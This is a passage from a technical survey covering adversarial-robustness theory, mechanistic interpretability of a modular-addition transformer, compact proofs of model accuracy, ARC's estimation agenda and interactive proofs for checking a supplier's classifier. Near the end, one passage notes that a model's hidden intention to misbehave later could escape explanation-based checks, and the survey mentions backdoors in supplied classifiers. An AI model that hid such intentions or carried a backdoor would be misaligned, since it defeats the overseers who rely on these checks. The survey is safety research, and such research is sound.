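The number of examples that robustness requires in this problem grows roughly as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm, whatever the size or design of the network it trains, has an expected robust error of nearly one half.

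The gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a problem whose features are all exactly 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values removes any change smaller than 1. This undoes the attack, unlike the rounding defences that only hid the gradient. Handwritten digits are mostly black and white, and adding a rounding step gave nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. This may be why robustness was so much easier to achieve on digits than on CIFAR-10.

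On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found the same overfitting that Yang and colleagues found later. The gains that others have since made with generated images also suggest that data was a real bottleneck, though it may not be the fundamental one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that if one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough to find one almost as good, given unlimited computing time. The Gaussian problem has essentially 2^d candidates, so about d examples suffice. Robust learning can therefore need more data in high dimensions, but in problems like this one the amount does not grow exponentially with dimension.

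### Why a learner may have to look outside its class

These data requirements are for particular distributions, but learning theorists also ask how many examples are enough for any distribution. For ordinary accuracy, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules the learner considers. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give any one number either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no".

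If a class of rules has finite VC dimension, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors will, with enough examples, do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. This learner is proper, meaning it returns a rule from the class. An improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote among several rules.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, found a class with a VC dimension of 1 for which every proper learner fails to be robust, however many examples it sees. A small version of the construction uses 300 images of cats whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each rule in the class answers "cat" everywhere except at 100 points, each near a different image, and no two rules share any of these points. Every rule therefore classifies all the unaltered images correctly.

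Suppose new images come from a group of 200 for which one rule has no secret points nearby. A learner sees 100 of the group and picks a rule that is safe near all of them. It cannot tell which of the 200 images it has not seen also belong to the group, so on average its rule has secret points near 50 of the group's images, and its robust error is 25%. Montasser and colleagues combined problems of this kind for every sample size into a single class, so more data does not help. But a vote among any three of the rules is right everywhere, because at most one is wrong at any point. The vote is not in the class, so only an improper learner can return it.

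They also proved that improper learning always works when the VC dimension is finite, but their method could need exponentially many examples in that dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced this to a number proportional to the VC dimension. The algorithm draws many random resamples of the training data, finds the rule with the lowest robust training error on each, and takes a majority vote. With VC dimension v and n examples, the robust error is of order v/n if the class contains a perfectly robust rule. Each rule may err on altered versions of many inputs, but an attacker has to find one change that makes most of the rules err at once, and Montasser proved that such a change exists for few inputs.

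Robust learning of some classes with a VC dimension of 10 still takes at least 2,047 training runs, however much data is available, whereas ordinary learning takes only three. Many natural classes need far fewer than 2,047. The theorem also assumes that each run finds the lowest possible robust training error, which adversarial training only approximates. For networks with more parameters than training images, v is usually larger than n, so the bound gives no guarantee.

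### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Take n examples with d dimensions each and a model with p parameters. If the model fits the labels more closely than their noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is, up to logarithmic factors, at least of order

√(nd/p)

A model normally needs only about n parameters to fit n labels, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least about √d, where d is the input dimension. Keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded as d grows takes about nd parameters. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. For a small MNIST network with p = 79,510 parameters, the approximate lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, √(nd/p), is about 24.

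The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise, that the model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and that these are not enormous. The most important assumption is isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function is almost constant over most of the data. If f has a Lipschitz constant of L, then

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. Gaussian data and points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property when scaled suitably.

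The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of 1 and −1. Because the function is almost constant, it can rarely be close to both labels, and the chance that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

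Digit images vary in fewer than 784 independent ways, since the corner pixels, for example, are nearly always black. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law also holds with a smaller effective dimension in place of d. With L = 1, c = 1 and t = 0.5, reducing the dimension from 784 to 15 raises the isoperimetry bound from less than 10⁻⁴² to 0.31.

For the digits, Bubeck and Sellke consider effective dimensions between 15 and 150, which give between 0.9 and 9 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. This is closer to the law than to the old rule of one parameter per example, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. For ImageNet, they assume an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of colour values in an image and predict that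 robust networks need 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than such networks had in 2021. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, which some robust networks already had. They warn that such estimates may not measure the relevant dimension, so the prediction depends on an unknown value.

Stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise also avoids the law's limit. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping made networks more robust. Training a small network to copy a large one does not avoid the limit, because the small network still has too few parameters.

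Several later results change what the law covers:

- *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, drops isoperimetry. For arbitrary data in a bounded region, the bound falls to order √(n/p), so the factor of d disappears. A second bound, n^(1/d), holds for any number of parameters, but for the digits it is only 1.01.
- Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, keeps the factor of d under a weaker form of isoperimetry, in which large deviations are more common. However, the proof's conditions limit the model to at most about 16 parameters per example. Peter shows that some limit of this kind is necessary, so the full requirement of nd parameters does not follow for such data when d is large.
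- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes the limit on the size of the parameters for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, at the cost of one logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that the limit is necessary for networks with one more layer.
- Von Berg and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, treat classification. As Peter summarises the result, a classifier that fits all n examples has an average distance to its decision boundary of at most order p/(n√d), where p is now the logarithm of the number of available classifiers. A constant distance would then need a p of about n√d, or 1.7 million for the digits instead of 47 million.

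The required size therefore depends on the measure of robustness and the assumptions about the data. Size alone also does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on a simple type of model that stays fragile however many parameters it has.

### Robust classifiers that nobody can find efficiently

A robust classifier may exist even when no efficient algorithm can learn it. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs such a problem from a pseudo-random generator, a program that expands a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. For example, one class could consist of truly random strings of 1,000 bits, and the other of 1,000-bit strings that a generator makes from 500 random bits.

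The generator can make at most 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible strings. Fewer than one in two billion strings are within 100 bit changes of any possible output, so a truly random string is almost certainly further away. A classifier could check whether an input is within 50 changes of a possible output, and an attacker who can change 50 bits would almost never fool it. But no efficient algorithm can tell the generator's outputs from truly random strings, even without an attacker.

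Bubeck, Lee and colleagues made the robust classifier fast to run by using a generator with a secret key, the two prime factors of a large number. Anyone with the key can recognise the generator's outputs quickly. Without it, a learner with realistic computing time does little better than guessing, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. The researchers then added to each input a number that reveals the label but differs between labels by less than the attacker is allowed to change. This makes ordinary learning trivial, because the learner can read the label from that number. Robust learning remains as hard as before because an attacker can erase the number, even though a fast robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples would identify it if computing time were unlimited.

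Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn had earlier proved a similar result without cryptography, for learners that use only averages over the data, as gradient descent and many other common methods do. In their problem, a simple linear classifier is accurate, but robust learning takes exponentially many such averages.

These barriers concern finding a robust network, whereas the NP-hardness result concerns verifying a finished one. The proofs show that computation can be the obstacle, but they rely on data designed to hide a key, so they do not show that it is the obstacle for photographs. Even so, they undermine the argument that a robust classifier must be learnable because one exists, whether the evidence for its existence is the separation result of Yang and colleagues or the observation that people recognise objects robustly.

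### Learning from labels that look wrong

The weak features in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues are predictive but easy to reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real images contain such features. They call a feature f useful if it is correlated with the label, meaning the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the shift δ that makes each y·f(x + δ) as small as possible. A weak feature in the earlier problem has an average of η, and a shift of 2η changes it to −η.

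Ilyas and colleagues made a small adversarial change to each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network assigned it a new class they had chosen, then changed the label to match. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images with good accuracy, even though the training set looks full of errors to a person.

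In one version, the new class was random, so what a person sees in the image barely helped predict the label. In another, all images of a class received the same wrong label. If all dogs are labeled "cat", a network that relies on what people see should call a dog in the test set a cat. Good accuracy on real dogs means that the network learned from the adversarial changes instead, and that these changes contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

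They also tried to remove such patterns. For each original image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same internal activity for both. They gave the new image the original's label. Ordinary training on these new images produced a network with substantial robustness. When they used an ordinary network to build the images, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The results were similar for networks of other designs, so the images did not merely encode one network's weights.

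If different networks learn the same fragile patterns, that would explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another. It would also partly explain why robust networks are less accurate, since they have to ignore patterns that help on the test set.

Other researchers dispute how many adversarial examples this explanation covers. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore closer to plain errors, and the experiment does not establish what share. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) accepts that the patterns are useful for standard classifiers but, after comparing different kinds of training, rejects the conclusion that they are real features of the data.

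*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether the patterns belong to the objects in the pictures or are artifacts. An artifact of how people collected or processed the images would help on a test set from the same source but might fail on any other. The experiment cannot settle this, because its test images come from the same source as its training images.

Networks use these patterns, whatever the patterns' origin, which makes the networks harder to explain. Ilyas and colleagues point out that an explanation in familiar terms, such as ears and tails, may hide features that an ordinary network depends on. They conclude that explanations that are both faithful to the network and meaningful to people may require changing how the network is trained.

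## Recovering the algorithm a network has learned and proving things from it

A faithful explanation of a network could make proofs about it much shorter. Interval bounds cannot prove that y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) is always 0, and an exact tool has to split the problem into cases by the sign of x. The proof takes one line if you notice that doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. If a network adds up 300 of these expressions, each with its own input, the same argument covers all 2^300 combinations of input signs.

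But training rarely produces a weight of exactly 2. Suppose the network computes 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2.01x). "The two terms cancel" is still a good description, but it is strictly false, so a proof can't rely on it alone. The output is actually −0.01·ReLU(x), which lies between −0.01 and 0 when x is between −1 and 1. A proof based on understanding therefore needs both a simple account of the network and a bound on how far the network departs from it.

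Mechanistic interpretability can supply an account of the algorithm a network has learned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Mike Winer works, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

### A network that adds on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the best-known complete account of a trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and the output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. Four attention heads move information between positions in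 the input, and a layer of 512 ReLUs processes the result.

They found that the network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the angle for a is w·a, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by its sine and cosine. The attention heads and ReLUs then add the angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The last layer uses a similar identity to give each candidate answer c a score proportional to

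cos(w(a + b − c))

When c is correct, w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns, and the cosine has its highest value, 1. The network computes this cosine for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results.

With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.9985, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. With five frequencies of equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at others. For 100 + 50, for example, the answer 38 scores about −2.

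These scores depend only on a + b − c, so checking the 112 nonzero values of this difference proves the algorithm correct for all 12,769 pairs. Extending this proof to the network also requires showing that its real scores stay close to the ideal ones. An error of less than 1.2 in every score, on the same scale, would be small enough.

### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues found evidence for their account in the network's weights and in the outputs of its ReLUs. They decomposed the weights that encode the input numbers into frequencies and found that only six of 56 had a noticeable size, and the later layers hardly used one of those six. The map from the ReLUs to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the other five frequencies, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the map's size. For 433 of the 512 ReLUs, a simple formula in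 a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in output.

Such patterns could exist in a network without affecting its answers, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which was originally 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the output of the ReLU layer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing with equal probabilities. Replacing the 433 ReLUs with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

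This evidence is strong, but all of it concerns averages. The ideal formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores, which does not limit the error on any particular input pair. This hardly matters for a network with 12,769 possible inputs, because anyone can test them all.

The account also explained a puzzle called grokking. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the data, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores at different points in training. After about 1,400 passes, removing them began to hurt performance on the training pairs, so the network was replacing memorised answers with the general algorithm long before test accuracy improved. The improvement came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the remaining memorised answers.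 Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never made the transition.

### How far the account generalises

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a list, and found related structure. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks trained on modular addition also rely on a few frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes mathematically how such frequencies emerge from random starting weights in a two-layer network.

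However, networks that solve the same task can work differently inside. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism. Simple one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113, while transformers used far fewer. As its title suggests, the paper looks for a single abstract algorithm behind these differences. A proof about a particular network would still have to deal with that network's weights, though an abstract description may be good science.

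Other tasks have been harder to analyze. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some modular operations have no known neat algorithm to look for, so it relies on statistical signs of periodic structure. According to *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), theory cannot yet fully explain how transformers do even modular addition.

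*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) asks how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. The theory compares the network with the closest alternative mechanism for which the claim is false, and measures how much evidence each trial gives on average against that alternative. Suppose that after the removal of some component, the network still answers correctly in 99% of trials, whereas the closest alternative would do so in 90%. The evidence per trial is

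0.99·ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.071

By the usual rule for such tests, a one-in-a-thousand chance of error requires about ln(1000)/0.071, or 97, trials. The paper proves that an experimenter who chooses each experiment based on the results so far needs, to leading order, no more trials than one who knew the mechanism from the start. But if two mechanisms give the same results in every available experiment, the evidence per trial is zero, and no number of trials can distinguish them.

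### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of networks to prove how accurate they are over all their inputs. The study trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all and compare the result with shorter proofs. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

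Each network has a single attention head and no ReLUs. The head gives each of the four numbers a share of attention that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the number's size. It then copies the numbers into the scores in proportion to their shares. A direct path from the last number to the scores has little effect.

The averages that Gross and colleagues report suggest that an input is harder when a number just below the largest is repeated. For the input 21, 20, 5, 3, the 21 gets about 77% of the attention and the 20 gets 23%, so "21" leads "20" by about 12 points. For 21, 20, 20, 20, the three copies of 20 together get 47%, and the lead falls to about 1.5. Entries in the direct path average about 2.5 in size, so they could reverse the answer in the second case.

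A compact proof has two parts: a program that computes a number from the weights, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Researchers use their explanation of how the network works only to design the program. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program uses the worst case. If the explanation is wrong, the number is low but is still a valid lower bound on the accuracy.

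The first shortcut uses the structure of attention. Let aᵢ be the attention score of the number in position i, sᵢ the lead that copying this number would give the correct answer over some wrong answer, and e the effect of the direct path. The correct answer wins exactly when

Σ exp(aᵢ)·(sᵢ + e) > 0

Each position contributes its own term, so a mixture of different smaller numbers can do no more harm than repeating the most harmful one, apart from small effects of position that the program bounds. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. This reduces the work from the order of 64⁴ to 64³, and computing shared quantities once reduces it further.

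Shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three values by considering two at a time and taking separate worst cases for different parts of the network. This can make the bound much looser than necessary. For example, if one part contributes 10y and another −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is between 0 and 0.1, their separate minimums add up to −10, although the true total is never below 0. Moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums gives the correct bound of 0. The table shows how much this regrouping helped.

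| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check three values at a time | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Check two at a time, with regrouping | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check two at a time, without regrouping | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The three-value proof takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the operations by only another factor of 16 loses another 25 points.

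Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the network. The researchers measured understanding by counting the values still needed to describe the network's behaviour once the proof's assumptions are granted, so a lower count means more understanding. A proof that tries every input assumes nothing, so its count is 2³⁰, or 64 scores for each input. For the proof that checks three values at a time, the count is about 2¹⁴. The bound was also tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. For one family of proofs, a measure of this match accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

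### Why noise blocks short proofs

The attention scores in these networks depend almost entirely on the size of each number. The strongest pattern in the matrix that produces them is about 620 times as large as the next one. This matrix is a product of four others, and Gross and colleagues tried to make the proof even shorter by simplifying each of the four separately. They could prove nothing useful this way, because the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

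If 32 errors of size 0.1 are added together, the total is 3.2 in the worst case, but typically about 0.57 if their signs are random, which is smaller by a factor of √32. Over four successive steps, the ratio between the worst case and the typical error grows to about 1,000. In a network with layers 4,096 wide, it reaches about 10¹⁸ after ten steps. A proof has to use the worst case unless it can show that the errors partly cancel, and the obvious way to show this is to multiply out the matrices, which is the work the proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors cancel, except that nothing makes them have the same sign.

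*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations, because a good explanation should allow a bound that is both tight and quick to compute. It also cites later applications by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Gross and colleagues repeated their work on 604 more networks with other input lengths. They acknowledge that the task is a toy one, that the proofs gave them no important new insight into the networks, and that they could not compress the part of the proof about copying. A guarantee of 95.31% is also weak, because an attacker might need only one input from the remaining 4.69%, and an unlucky user might enter one by chance.

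### Heuristic arguments

If there is no reason for the errors to line up, one could assume that they don't. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want to make this reasoning precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revises the estimate. Mathematicians often reason this way about questions they cannot settle. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong, but it does not have to assume the worst case, in which the errors all line up.

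Take y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) again, with x equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each of the two terms has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 5/12. If they were unrelated, the variance of y would be 5/12 + 5/12, or about 0.83, so y would typically be about 0.9 away from its mean of 0. Someone now points out that the two terms are always equal. The covariance is therefore also 5/12, and the revised variance is

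5/12 + 5/12 − 2 × 5/12 = 0

The first estimate was reasonable given what the estimator had taken into account, and one additional fact corrected it.

A procedure for doing this on any problem would need rules about which connections to accept. Otherwise, someone could push an estimate up or down by pointing out only the connections that move it that way. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is to find a procedure that handles the intuitively valid arguments without accepting spurious ones.

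Missing a connection between events can make a catastrophe seem much less likely than it is. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities, while observing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸. But if two of the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate that assumes independence.

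### Estimating rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares practical methods for estimating how often, over a given distribution of inputs, a small transformer's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) is a particular rare one. Ordinary sampling fails when this probability is well below one divided by the number of samples. The token then almost never appears, so the estimate is usually zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

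One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, samples them more often than they naturally occur, and gives them less weight to correct for this. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a simple distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the token. Suppose the target token's score is on average 10 points below the level it needs, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a normal distribution, we can estimate the token's probability at about 3 × 10⁻⁷ without ever having seen it.

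Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was mildly disappointing for research on heuristic arguments, which are closer to activation extrapolation. But importance sampling, like an attack, relies on a search, and it can badly underestimate the probability of a failure that the search does not find.

The choice of error measure matters a great deal here. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹², so squared error hardly penalises a method that misses the event entirely. Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

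p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of alternative measures, because an underestimate can hide a danger, while an overestimate wastes an auditor's effort. The paper also introduces a method that approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of all inputs reach the first score level, and a tenth of those reach the next, and so on, the ninth level has a probability of 10⁻⁹. Estimating nine probabilities of one tenth takes far fewer samples than waiting for a one-in-a-billion event, provided the method can generate representative inputs at each level.

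### Estimates without running the network

ARC moved from language models to simpler networks after this study, as Hilton explains in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Its current goal is the matching sampling principle, which *Competing with sampling* sets out. Averaging a network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, at most roughly as long as the network itself, that lets an algorithm get an equally good estimate in the same time by reasoning from the weights. ARC hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network would greatly outperform it on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

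An explanation could state the answer without any reasoning behind it, so the full version of the conjecture requires good answers to many randomly chosen questions about the network. This version is still imprecise because ARC has no formal definition of reasoning from the weights. People would not need to understand the explanations, which may be as large and unreadable as the network. ARC hopes that a program could build them during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

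The main result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies plain layered networks whose inputs are Gaussian noise. Its algorithm passes a summary of the whole distribution through the network, one layer at a time, instead of individual inputs. The summary consists of cumulants, which include each neuron's mean and variance, the covariances between neurons, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm calculates exactly how each linear layer changes the cumulants and approximates the effect of each ReLU. For example, if a ReLU's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output can be calculated directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an estimate from 10,000 random samples is typically off by about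 0.006.

For networks with a fixed number of layers of width n, the researchers proved that their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. The proof applies to networks that use polynomial functions in place of ReLUs, and only when the target accuracy is fairly high. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. However, it often took longer to run because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.

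The results for rare events matter more for safety. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N samples would take. An estimate from N samples would nearly always have been zero. The team also used the algorithm's estimates to train one network to imitate another, but this did not work better than ordinary training.

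People want guarantees about trained networks, but this method depends on the network being random. It keeps track of the simplest departures from a Gaussian distribution and ignores most of the others. Training can make some of the ignored ones important, and the algorithm cannot detect which. ARC suggests that an explanation updated at each training step could list them, but has not yet shown that this works. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, which would cover training, to be much harder.

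### Whether large networks have usable explanations

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, divides its plan into two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising regularity they have found in a computation. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. He also concedes that no one can predict from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve simple mathematics problems, and that there seems to be no hope of doing so soon.

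Sceptics doubt that large networks have any description that is both short and faithful, and they are partly right. A network that has memorised a million unrelated telephone numbers has no description much shorter than the list. Even the modular-addition network at first memorised thousands of sums, and it became easy to describe only once weight decay had removed the memorised answers. Language models have to store a vast number of facts, so most of their content may never become simple in this way.

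Evidence from language models also favours the sceptics, at least about current tools. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found unexpected behaviour in language models and tested how editing the prompt changed it. AI agents with tools for reading the models' internal activity predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. If an explanation can't improve a prediction about one prompt, it is far from supporting a proof about all prompts. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a debate in the field between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches.

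These findings count mainly against explanations that people can read. ARC's proposal allows an explanation to be as long as the network itself, so a list of a million telephone numbers would be acceptable, and the failure of current tools is little evidence against it. But ARC's position has less evidence than the case for human understanding, which is supported by work on a few small trained networks. No one has demonstrated ARC's kind of explanation on a fully trained network of any practical use.

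A long explanation might also leave out the behaviour that matters most. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that a model's hidden intention to misbehave later contributes nothing to its performance in training, so a search for explanations of that performance might miss the intention unless it also covers countless other things that don't affect performance. Someone who had returned to ARC replied that the organisation has much clearer answers in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* would prefer a less ambitious project that tests the assumptions behind existing interpretability methods over one that seeks a universal theory.

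Christiano says his technical bet is specific enough to fail visibly. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. The obvious test is whether ARC's estimates can beat sampling on a trained network.

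## Checking a model or an answer supplied by someone else

Bound computation, case splitting and ARC's estimates all start from a network's weights. A hospital that sends images to a supplier's classifier over the internet does not have the weights, and the supplier has an interest in making the classifier look good. The hospital may want to check four different claims:

- The classifier is nearly as accurate as possible.
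- A particular answer came from the promised classifier and not from a cheaper one.
- The answer is correct.
- The classifier hides nothing, such as a backdoor.

Evidence for one of these is usually weak evidence for the others. For example, a supplier can prove that the promised classifier produced a diagnosis even if the diagnosis is wrong.

An interactive proof lets a verifier check a claim made by a more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The verifier questions the prover, then accepts or rejects the claim. Completeness means that an honest prover can nearly always get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that no prover, however it cheats, can get a false claim accepted except with a tiny probability.

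Much of the verifier's strength comes from asking random questions. Suppose the prover claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Recomputing the product the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random vector r and check whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. The prover must commit to C before it learns r, because otherwise it could construct a wrong C that passes for that vector.

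### Checking accuracy with less data than learning takes

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, applied this idea to the first claim. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) explains the motivation: training takes so much data and computation that nobody can repeat it just to check the result. The method is called PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", the standard definition of successful learning. The verifier should accept a model h only if

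error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any rule in the class) + ε

and may be wrong about this only with a small probability.

The verifier can easily estimate the left side with an ordinary test set, whatever the size of the model. The lowest possible error is much harder to estimate because it depends on every rule the supplier could have chosen. Without help, the verifier would generally need about d/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class, and with that many it could learn a good model itself.

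A prover can help by pointing out mistakes that no rule can avoid. Suppose a rule diagnoses a disease when a blood value is above some threshold, and the supplier's threshold is wrong for 10% of patients. The prover names two values, a and b, with a no higher than b. It claims that 9% of all patients have the disease and a value below a, and that another 9% are healthy and have a value above b. The verifier only has to check these two percentages. If they are right, any threshold of at least a misses the first group, and any lower threshold gives a false alarm for the second, because it is also below b. Every threshold is therefore wrong for at least 9% of patients, so the supplier's is within one percentage point of the best.

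The positive result extends this to d groups of patients, each with its own threshold. This class has VC dimension d. The prover now makes claims about every group, but the verifier can test them together without estimating each one. For example, suppose the prover claims that patients are spread evenly over 10,000 groups. If they are actually spread evenly over only 5,000, a sample of 1,000 patients will contain about 100 pairs from the same group instead of 50. The extra pairs reveal that the claim is false, although the sample is far too small to estimate the size of any single group. For this class, the number of examples the verifier needs grows roughly as √d, whereas learning needs a number proportional to d.

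A prover does not always help this much. Goldwasser and colleagues found another class for which verification takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Mutreja and Shafer later proved that verification always takes at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, so the square-root saving is about the best possible. They also extended PAC verification from learned models to more general statistical algorithms, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes.

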